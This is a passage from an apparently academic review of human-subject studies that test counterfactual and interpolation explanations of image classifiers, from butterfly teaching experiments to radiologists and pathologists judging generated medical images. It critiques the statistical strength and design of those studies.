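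Like the isofactuals that Sixt and co-authors made with their INN, alterfactuals can also make relevant attributes look irrelevant because their effects cancel. With the classifier of coloured objects, if the object is red and the floor is cyan, an alterfactual can turn the object blue without affecting the score, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the object's colour never matters.

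## Other user experiments: teaching, prediction and interactive displays

Other experiments with counterfactual explanations use different tasks from Sixt and colleagues' study. Participants learn to tell two classes apart, predict a classifier's answers, or explore counterfactuals using interactive controls. People can often do well at these tasks without knowing which features the classifier uses.

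### Learning to tell two classes apart

The best result for generated transitions comes from teaching. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) taught students to distinguish between similar-looking Monarch and Viceroy butterflies, and between two kinds of simulated black hole. The black holes differ in how gas flows around them, and astronomers have no established description of how the resulting images differ.

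DIFFusion edits a real image with a diffusion model that takes its instructions from an image instead of a text. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, turns the image into a vector c that summarises its content. The method then shifts this vector towards the other class:

ĉ = c + ω · Δc

Here Δc is the average vector of the target class minus the average vector of the original class, and ω sets the strength of the change.

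Generating a picture from ĉ alone would produce an arbitrary Viceroy. To produce a Viceroy version of this particular Monarch, the method adds noise to the original image in steps and records how far the model's prediction of the less noisy image is from the real one at each step. It adds these differences back as corrections when it generates the new picture. For example, if the model predicts 0.5 for a pixel when given c, and the real value is 0.7, the correction is 0.2. If the model predicts 0.6 when given ĉ, the pixel becomes 0.8. When ω is 0, the result is roughly the original image, and gradually raising ω produces an interpolation.

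DIFFusion edits images without using a classifier. Three networks trained on the same classes checked the results, and participants saw only edits that changed the networks' combined answer. Like ECINN, DIFFusion follows the difference between class averages, so its pictures show how the classes differ in the data. Chiquier's group demonstrates this with two grasses, one from dry and one from humid regions, where the edits changed the landscape more than the plant.

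In the experiment, three groups of ten students had three minutes to study. The students were volunteers who received baked goods, and none knew the images beforehand. One group looked at a folder of labelled real images the whole time. The other two spent one minute on that folder and one minute on transitions in each direction, made either by DIFFusion or by the best competing method. Everyone then labelled 50 test images, half from each class.

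| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Real images and competing transitions | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Real images and DIFFusion transitions | 90.8% | 87.8% |

Students taught with DIFFusion's transitions labeled about 6 more of the 50 black holes correctly (P = 0.016) and 13 more of the 50 butterflies (P = 0.004) than students taught with real images alone. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because each group had only ten people. Rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, run from 2 to 22 percentage points for black holes and from 9 to 43 for butterflies. Chiquier and colleagues don't mention assigning the students to groups at random.

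Students learned no more from the competing method's butterfly edits than from the folder, even though those edits changed the three networks' combined answer every time, as DIFFusion's did. The edits left out the dark line across the Viceroy's wings, the feature entomologists look for. Changing a classifier's answer therefore does not guarantee that people can learn the difference from the picture.

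DIFFusion's transitions show several differences at once. For the butterflies, the project page for *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* lists the line across the wings, the size and spots of the head, and the shape of the spots along the wing edges. A student who noticed only the line might still have labelled nearly all the butterflies correctly, so the scores don't show whether anyone separated these features. The scores do suggest that irrelevant changes didn't obscure the relevant ones.

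People can learn to tell two classes apart without learning which features a classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises Viceroys by the plants they sit on. A faithful interpolation would change the plants, and people who learned from it would do badly on photographs with other plants. DIFFusion's transitions might teach them to recognise the butterflies well, but would not show them the classifier's mistake. A faithful explanation of a bad classifier can therefore score poorly in a teaching experiment.

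### Marking the difference in real photographs

Earlier teaching experiments used classifiers to point out differences between real photographs. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts with two photographs of birds that the network assigns to different species. The network divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and describes every cell with 512 numbers. The method tries replacing the numbers for each cell of the first photograph with those for each cell of the second, 2,401 pairs in all, and keeps the replacement that most raises the score for the second species. It repeats this search until the predicted species changes, which took 5.3 replacements on average for similar species. The user sees both photographs with the matching regions marked, such as the two beaks.

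Goyal's group tested marked regions as a teaching aid on 26 machine learning graduate students. In each short session, students learned two species from nine training images and then labelled five test images. After a wrong answer in training, they saw the marked regions, a Grad-CAM heatmap or only a message that the answer was wrong. They labelled 78.8% of the test images correctly after training with marked regions, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with neither.

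The advantage over Grad-CAM amounts to one more correct answer in about 22. It was significant only at a confidence level of 51%, and the advantage over no explanation only at 87%, while researchers usually require 95%. Nine people who knew nothing about machine learning improved from 61.7% correct answers without explanations to 72.4% with marked regions. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

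Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, noted that Goyal's students could also have learned from parts of the photographs outside the marked regions. They therefore darkened everything outside the regions they marked and told learners to ignore it. They chose the regions by multiplying three heatmaps, so that a region stands out only if it supports the predicted species, doesn't support the other species, and makes the network confident.

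The learners had to distinguish two warblers that differ in more than colour. Before training, all of them answered "Don't know". After seeing ten pairs of photographs, they labelled 95% of the test images correctly. Learners who saw the same kind of pairs fully lit reached 77%, and those who saw randomly chosen regions reached 60%. Wang and Vasconcelos don't report the number of learners or any measure of uncertainty, so it is hard to say how reliable these averages are.

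This comparison is useful because the fully lit pairs are a plain example display. If the result holds up, directing people's attention to the right part of a real photograph can help a great deal, without any generated images. But like a heatmap, a lit beak doesn't show whether its colour or its shape matters.

### Predicting the classifier's answer

A prediction task at least concerns the classifier itself. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, explained a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, where the disease appears as cloudy areas in the lungs. They trained one generator to turn X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of diseased ones, and another to do the reverse. Translating an X-ray to the other class and back had to restore the original, and the classifier had to assign each translated picture to the other class. With this last requirement, 94.7% of the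 translated pictures changed the classifier's answer, compared with 37.8% without it.

The study had 118 online participants, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. Each saw 12 X-rays with one type of explanation, either counterfactual images or heatmaps from one of two established methods, LIME and LRP. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's diagnosis and then learned what it was. The classifier misdiagnosed half of the X-rays, so a radiologist who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the classifier did too would have predicted its diagnosis only 50% of the time.

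A slider faded the original X-ray into its counterfactual or its heatmap. The intermediate pictures were blends of the two images, unlike those in the interpolations described earlier. Blending works for cloudy lungs, which can plausibly become a little clearer or cloudier, but it would show two faint pairs of legs if Peeky's legs had to move.

People shown counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers much better than people shown LIME heatmaps (d = 1.55) or LRP heatmaps (d = 1.47). An effect size of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random person from the counterfactual group would outscore a random person from a heatmap group about 86% of the time.

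However, the counterfactual reveals the classifier's prediction, because it always shows the class that the classifier did *not* predict. If the lungs get clearer as the slider moves, the prediction must have been "pneumonia", and if they get cloudier, it must have been "healthy". Participants who worked this out could predict every answer for which the counterfactual had succeeded, even if they could not predict the answer for a new X-ray shown on its own. Heatmaps don't reveal the prediction in this way, because they highlight similar regions for both answers. The large effect may therefore be weak evidence of how well people understood the classifier.

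Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the classifier bases its predictions on, which is a better test of whether they had identified a feature. Two annotators gave points to descriptions that mentioned cloudiness or clarity. People shown counterfactuals again did better, with effect sizes of 0.66 against LIME and 0.85 against LRP. Those shown heatmaps, which can show where a property is but not what it is, often named places instead, such as the abdomen, the spine or the armpits.

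But the scoring assumed that the classifier relies on cloudiness because cloudiness defines the disease in the dataset. The researchers did not measure which attributes the classifier used, as Sixt's group did for Peeky and Stretchy. A participant who correctly noticed that the classifier also responded to the abdomen would have got no credit. The study also had no group that saw real example images and no group that saw no explanations, so it shows only that counterfactuals beat these two kinds of heatmap.

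### Giving users control over the changes

If people could choose which features a counterfactual may change, they could test one feature at a time. In a laboratory study with 64 students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested whether this control helps (*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, 2026). The study used tables of numbers, not images. Each case had five input features (A to E) and a yes-or-no outcome, F. Features A, B and C influenced the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it.

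All participants could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked during a 30-minute session. One group had no further options. For a second group, the computer randomly varied which features were more likely to change and excluded some. The remaining participants controlled these settings themselves with sliders. The design was meant to avoid giving users of the interactive display more information than the other participants, as earlier studies had often done.

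| Measure | No control | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

Giving users control didn't improve their understanding. The group with sliders also scored slightly lower than the others on which features influence the outcome, though not significantly. Users with sliders excluded about a third of the features on average, so they did use the option to narrow down the changes. They also found the task more frustrating than people without any control did, and felt they understood less.

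With about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from user control. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.6 points better to 1.2 points worse than no control. Kölmel and colleagues also suggest that the task was too simple for control to make much difference. Every group had counterfactuals, so the study can't show how much they contributed.

The results may not carry over to images. In the table, participants could see exactly which features had changed, because unchanged ones appeared as dashes. Someone who edits a photograph has to check whether anything else changed. On the other hand, image users usually have no list of five features, and choosing what to test could be even harder.

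### Are plain examples hard to beat elsewhere?

Two experiments from 2021 also found that simple displays of real images do surprisingly well, although neither tested interpolations. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) studied synthetic images called feature visualisations. To make one, a computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a particular unit in a network responds as strongly as possible. Advocates expected these images to isolate what causes the response, which is hard to do with real photographs. A dog's eyes usually appear with its face, for example, so it is hard to tell which of them the unit responds to. Interpolations are meant to have a similar advantage over real examples.

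Participants saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered. They had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more strongly. With 50 people per condition, the averages were 67% correct with feature visualisations (the abstract gives 68%), 67% with either real images or a mixture, and 66% with real images blurred except for one important patch. People without reference images averaged 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63%.

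The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than real ones. This task comes closer than teaching to testing isolated features, because participants had to predict the effect of removing part of an image. But the task concerned single units, and a unit's response may have little influence on the predicted class. Feature visualisations also look strange and, unlike interpolations, don't start from a real picture.

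Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph in the network's feature space. The test images included adversarial examples.

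| Display | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM or a heatmap of the most prominent object. They did about as well with that heatmap as with Grad-CAM, even though the heatmap came from a separate network unrelated to the classifier. The task therefore can't have depended much on understanding the classifier.

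For dog breeds, no display beat the confidence score alone overall, and similar images made people significantly less accurate at judging labels, mainly because of the adversarial examples. For these, the similar images often showed a breed that looked almost the same as the dog in the photograph, so people accepted the wrong label. On unaltered dog photographs, people with similar images judged 82.9% of the labels correctly, the best result of any display. Real examples evidently help when people can see the relevant difference, but can mislead them when it is too subtle.

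### Why the teaching results and the grid comparison differ

Students in Chiquier's study learned much more from generated transitions than from real images, but participants in Sixt's study did not do significantly better with interpolations than with the example grid.

Sixt's participants lost points if they judged a slight change in the background to be relevant. Chiquier's students, however, never had to say whether the background mattered, so they could be mistaken about it and still label every butterfly correctly by looking at the wings. On the three relevant attributes alone, Sixt's interpolations had an advantage of 11.5 points, close to the 12.2 points for black holes, although these numbers measure different things.

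The differences that people had to find also varied in difficulty. Sixt's grid left little room for improvement on the legs and block shape, and interpolations helped most with the weaker colour bias. The butterflies were difficult because their distinguishing marks are small and easy to miss among differences in pose, lighting and background, and people who studied only real images did little better than chance. Transitions remove much of this variation, as interpolations did for colour.

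The displays also differed. Sixt's participants saw either generated rows or real images, while Chiquier's students saw both labelled real images and transitions, so they could look for a difference in the transitions and check it against the real images they had seen. The transitions were also videos, in which even a small change can be noticeable, while Sixt's rows were still pictures. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the generated images and how much from the animation or the combination with real examples.

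The comparison displays weren't equally strong either. Sixt's grid sorted images by the classifier's score, whereas Chiquier's folder showed labelled images without such an order. Better-chosen examples might have narrowed the gap. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) found that when people select images to teach others, they balance typical ones against varied ones, and that the balance depends on how many they can show. The paper leaves open whether synthetic examples can improve human learning.

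Sixt's comparison also had a larger sample, with more than 60 people per display, while Chiquier's had ten per group. With groups this small, only a large observed difference can reach significance, so significant results tend to overestimate the true effect. The butterfly result is strong enough that some benefit seems likely, but a larger study could well find a smaller benefit.

A direct test would use a butterfly classifier known to rely on the wing line and ignore the head. Participants could study sorted real photographs, still interpolations, animated interpolations, or real photographs with either kind of interpolation, all for the same length of time. They would then label new butterflies and say whether the classifier uses the line, the head or the background. Someone who learned to recognise Viceroys by their heads would label the butterflies well but misidentify the feature the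 classifier uses.

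## Use by medical experts

Researchers could mark people's answers about Peeky and Stretchy because they had measured which attributes the classifier uses. They have no such measurements for a classifier of X-rays or tumour tissue. But that classifier does a real diagnostic task, and nobody planted its faults. Specialists may also notice things that the mostly lay participants in Mertes and colleagues' study would miss, such as a tube that shows a patient has already had treatment.

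### Pathologists and tumour tissue

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, explained several classifiers of stained tissue. Their method, MoPaDi, compresses a small square of a microscope slide into 512 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. If the classifier is linear, the method changes the numbers along its weight vector, as with an INN. Otherwise it follows the gradient of the target class's logit. A diffusion model then turns the new numbers into a picture. Because the classifier has to work on MoPaDi's numbers, a hospital would have to train a new classifier to use the method, a drawback INNs share.

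Three board-certified pathologists looked at rows of four or five pictures and ticked on a checklist which features they saw in the first and last. They rated 52 rows for a classifier of microsatellite instability, a genetic trait of some bowel tumours. As the pictures changed towards high instability, orderly glands gave way to solid growth and more mucus appeared, and the opposite happened in the other direction. These changes match what pathologists know about such tumours. The changes also matched expectations for a classifier that distinguishes two lung cancers (32 rows) and one that distinguishes healthy from cancerous bowel tissue (30 rows, with a trainee as a fourth rater).

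The checklist made the answers easy to count, but limited them to features that the researchers had thought of. The counting rule was also lenient, because a feature counted as present if even one pathologist ticked it. If three pathologists each ticked a feature at random in 20% of pictures, it would count as present in 49%. The study also had no comparison display, so the pathologists might have ticked the same features after looking at real tissue sorted by the classifier's score.

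Many of the pictures also changed colour. Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour. To test this, Žigutytė's group made two hybrids of each pair of pictures, one with the original tissue in the new colours and one with the new tissue in the original colours. If f is the logit, the contribution of colour is

½ · [f(colour hybrid) − f(original)] + ½ · [f(new picture) − f(tissue hybrid)]

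This averages the effects of changing the colour first and changing it last. For example, if new colours alone raise the logit by 1, new tissue alone by 7, and both together by 9, colour contributes (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and tissue (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5.

Across 108 patients, the changes towards high instability raised the logit by a median of 8.9. Tissue contributed a median of 7.4 and colour 1.1, so the colour change was visible but had little effect on this classifier's output. The split is approximate because software can't separate stain from tissue perfectly. "Tissue" also includes glands, solid growth and mucus, which changed together. The classifier might respond to only one of them, and even then the pathologists would have ticked all three.

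The unchanged features were sometimes the informative ones. Some lung images kept features typical of squamous cell carcinoma, their original class, even after the classifier assigned them to adenocarcinoma. Only someone who knows what each cancer should look like would notice this, and it suggests that the classifier gives more weight to other features.

Other recent reader studies mainly test whether generated images look real, so, as with DiG-IN, their ratings provide little information about the classifier. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 generated and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which, and often gave both kinds middling realism scores. Six radiologists then assessed 100 generated images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports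 a similar test of retinal images with ophthalmologists and AI researchers. In the pathology study, four raters mistook 41.7% of the generated images for real ones.

### Attributes that nobody had listed

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used no predefined list of attributes. They trained StylEx, which changes one style coordinate at a time, on eight tasks, such as predicting low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye and abnormalities from chest X-rays. For each attribute, a panel saw five animated images and the changing predictions for each. An ophthalmologist or a radiologist first described the change. Social scientists and engineers then added their views, and the panel discussed what the attribute might mean.

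Some coordinates changed features that a checklist of symptoms would not have included. In the haemoglobin task, one coordinate made eyeliner thicker and denser, which raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. Women are more likely than men to have low haemoglobin and to wear eyeliner, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex. The network had also learned to predict sex, and its score for "female" rose with the eyeliner. For chest X-rays, one coordinate changed the exposure. The panel suspected that this reflected the use of portable machines, which produce more variable images and which staff use at the bedsides of sicker patients.

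Experts can find an explanation for almost any result. Changing one coordinate thickened the corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea that is more common in old age. The medical experts, who didn't yet know which way the prediction moved, reasoned that a thicker ring should go with poorer control of diabetes, but it made the classifier less likely to predict poor control. The panel then found a reason for the opposite direction. The screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. Plots of the data supported this explanation, and it may well be right. But if the experts had known the direction from the start, nobody would have learned that their first expectation was wrong. Other studies could easily take the same precaution of hiding the direction at first.

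The panel also saw only preselected attributes. Software kept about ten per classifier, and one expert in each field then chose among them based on whether the change was clearly visible, different from the others and physiologically plausible. Requiring plausibility could remove the strange features that an audit should find. The experts could see some changes but couldn't describe or explain them.

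StylEx measures how much each coordinate changes the classifier's prediction, so the uncertainty is mostly about whether the name given to a coordinate is accurate. As with DiffEx, an edit may also change something the name doesn't mention. Lang and colleagues compared the attributes with the medical literature, which can show whether an attribute is associated with a disease but not whether the classifier responds to it. They present their interpretations as hypotheses for further study.

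A written description can get even the direction of a change wrong. Lang's group reports in the results that darker, overexposed X-rays got higher abnormality scores, but the abstract refers to underexposure. Darkening and lightening some real X-rays by known amounts would show which is correct.

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from lookalikes. Researchers and consumers were using these classifiers, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Two dermatologists independently analysed generated images that altered the classifiers' predictions, in a randomised and blinded procedure. The classifiers used many characteristics that dermatologists trust, such as pigmentation patterns, but also medically irrelevant ones, according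 to *New Paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2024), an announcement by the University of Washington MSTP, the doctoral programme of two of the researchers.

Blinding should reduce the influence of expectations, and comparing two independent readers shows whether they agree. If both name the same change, it is probably in the images, but it may not be why the classifier's score changed.

### Feeling that one understands

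In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) asked 12 radiology residents about a classifier's diagnoses of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on six chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the residents first saw only the classifier's answer, then three explanations in random order: a heatmap, a video of two images from a CycleGAN (an image translator trained without the classifier), and a video made by progressive exaggeration, in which the classifier's score changed gradually. The residents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the system had reached its assessment.

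| Display | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Classifier's answer only | 3.14 |
| Heatmap | 3.31 |
| CycleGAN video | 3.24 |
| Gradual video | 3.72 |

Only the gradual video scored significantly higher than the answer alone (P = 0.018), and it did not score significantly higher than the other two explanations. The P value is only approximate because the analysis treated the 72 ratings for each display as independent, although they came from just 12 people. More importantly, nobody checked whether residents who felt they understood the classifier were right.

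The residents' comments give reason for doubt. In 23 responses to the answer without any explanation, residents justified a high rating by agreeing with the diagnosis or by assuming that the system reasons as they do. One assumed that the AI was "just measuring the width of the heart" compared with the chest. Someone who already believes this will easily see it confirmed in a video of a growing heart.

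Singla and colleagues measured the hearts in the pictures by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest, a ratio that doctors use to diagnose cardiomegaly. The ratio rose when the pictures changed towards a positive diagnosis and fell when they changed towards a negative one, so the residents who saw the heart grow were right about the pictures. The researchers conclude that the classifier uses clinically relevant information. However, the generator might enlarge the heart even if the classifier relied on something else, as in the earlier example of lipstick added along with a smile. To find out whether the classifier responds to heart size, one would instead have to change the heart size and measure the classifier's score.

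Residents also noticed changes in brightness and contrast that they considered irrelevant to the diagnosis. Singla's group suggests the classifier may have learned a shortcut. But residents mentioned such changes in 17 responses for each of the gradual and CycleGAN videos, and the CycleGAN video was made without the classifier. The changes may therefore come from the data or the generator.

Pacemakers could have misled readers in a similar way. When an original X-ray contained one, an object detector found it in only 52% of the generated versions, although the detector was only about 80% accurate. Further tests showed that pacemakers hardly affected the classifier's decisions, but a reader who saw one vanish as the score changed could easily have concluded that they did.

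The residents agreed more strongly that the changes were related to cardiomegaly for the gradual video (3.46) than for the CycleGAN video (2.83). *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), which applied a version of StylEx to chest X-rays, also had radiologists judge clinical relevance. Like the residents' ratings, these judgements don't depend on which features the classifier uses.

### More confidence, even in false alarms

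Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, chose a task with an answer key. They tested whether radiologists would trust a chest X-ray classifier more when it was right and less when it was wrong. To make the pictures, they used a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code z and reconstructs it with a decoder D. The new code is

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

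Dombrowski's search recalculates the direction after every step, but this method calculates it once and moves in a straight line. The decoded images form a short looping animation in which the features behind the prediction fade.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, assessed 240 positive predictions, 40 for each of six findings. Half were false alarms. The radiologists saw every prediction twice, once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with the animation and a heatmap derived from it, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

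The animation raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points (P = 0.01). Their confidence in false alarms also rose, by 0.04 points, when it should have fallen, but this change is well within chance (P = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues saw the rise as a warning about overconfidence, though they note that some of the labels may have been wrong. The gap in confidence between correct predictions and false alarms grew by 0.11 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.29, so it is unclear whether the animation helped the radiologists tell the two apart.

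A short follow-up, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), gives separate results for the two findings that benefited most. The last row below is calculated from these results and the overall averages.

| Finding | Change in confidence, correct predictions | Change in confidence, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 |
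| Other four findings, average | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |

For the other four findings, the animation raised confidence by about the same amount whether the classifier was right or wrong. The better results for masses and atelectasis could be due to chance, since each is based on 40 ratings and they were the best two of six.

For masses, though, the animation might have helped, because the classifier sometimes mistook a port (an implanted device for giving drugs) for a mass. The animation showed the port shrinking as the score fell, so a radiologist, who knows that a port isn't a tumour, could see what the classifier was responding to and that it was wrong. This is probably the best argument for showing interpolations to specialists.

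One radiologist was also sure that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, just because there was a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to drain the air, so a tube often means that someone has already diagnosed it. The heatmaps were consistent with this suspicion, as they barely overlapped with the areas experts had marked as pneumothorax. But this shows at most that the classifier relied on other parts of the image. Cohen's group didn't test whether it relied on the tube.

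The animations may also have omitted relevant features. Compressing and reconstructing an X-ray, with no other change, lowered the classifier's score by 0.12 on average when the disease was present. Some of what the classifier relied on was therefore lost before the animation began, and readers could not have identified it from the animation.

### Testing what an expert has named

Researchers can test the suspicion about chest tubes by changing only the tube. They should use a different tool from the one that made the animation, because that tool may have changed several things together. For example, they could use an image editor to erase the tube from X-rays of patients whose lungs have recovered, then compare the logits. They should also erase something harmless of similar size, such as a monitoring cable, to check whether the editing itself affects the logits. Adding tubes to X-rays of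 healthy people would test the reverse.

The size of the effect matters too. Suppose the animation lowers the logit by 3. If erasing the tube lowers it by 2.5 and erasing the cable by 0.1, the tube explains most of the change. If erasing the tube lowers it by only 0.3, the radiologist has probably named something that changed along with the real cause.

Experts can also check unedited images. If the classifier gives high scores to recovered patients with tubes and low scores to untreated patients without them, it probably relies on the tube. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients are, so this evidence is most useful alongside the edited images.

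Exposure is easy to change in software, and a photographer can photograph the same person with and without eyeliner, but nobody can remove the glands from a tumour and leave the rest unchanged. To isolate the pathologists' features, researchers would need either another generative model, which would have its own side effects, or real tissue samples that match in everything except the glands.

These tests cover only the changes that experts have named, and the experts in Lang's study couldn't put some changes into words. Researchers can still estimate how much is missing by making all the named changes at once and comparing the effect with the animation's. If the named changes lower the logit by 1 and the animation lowers it by 3, the experts have probably overlooked something important.

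The same tests would also allow a fair comparison with a simpler display, real images sorted by the classifier's score. One group of specialists could study interpolations and another could study the sorted images, and researchers could count how many of the attributes each group names affect the classifier. Neither the pathology study nor the two chest X-ray comparisons included sorted real images. A radiologist might well have spotted the chest tubes in a column of high-scoring X-rays.
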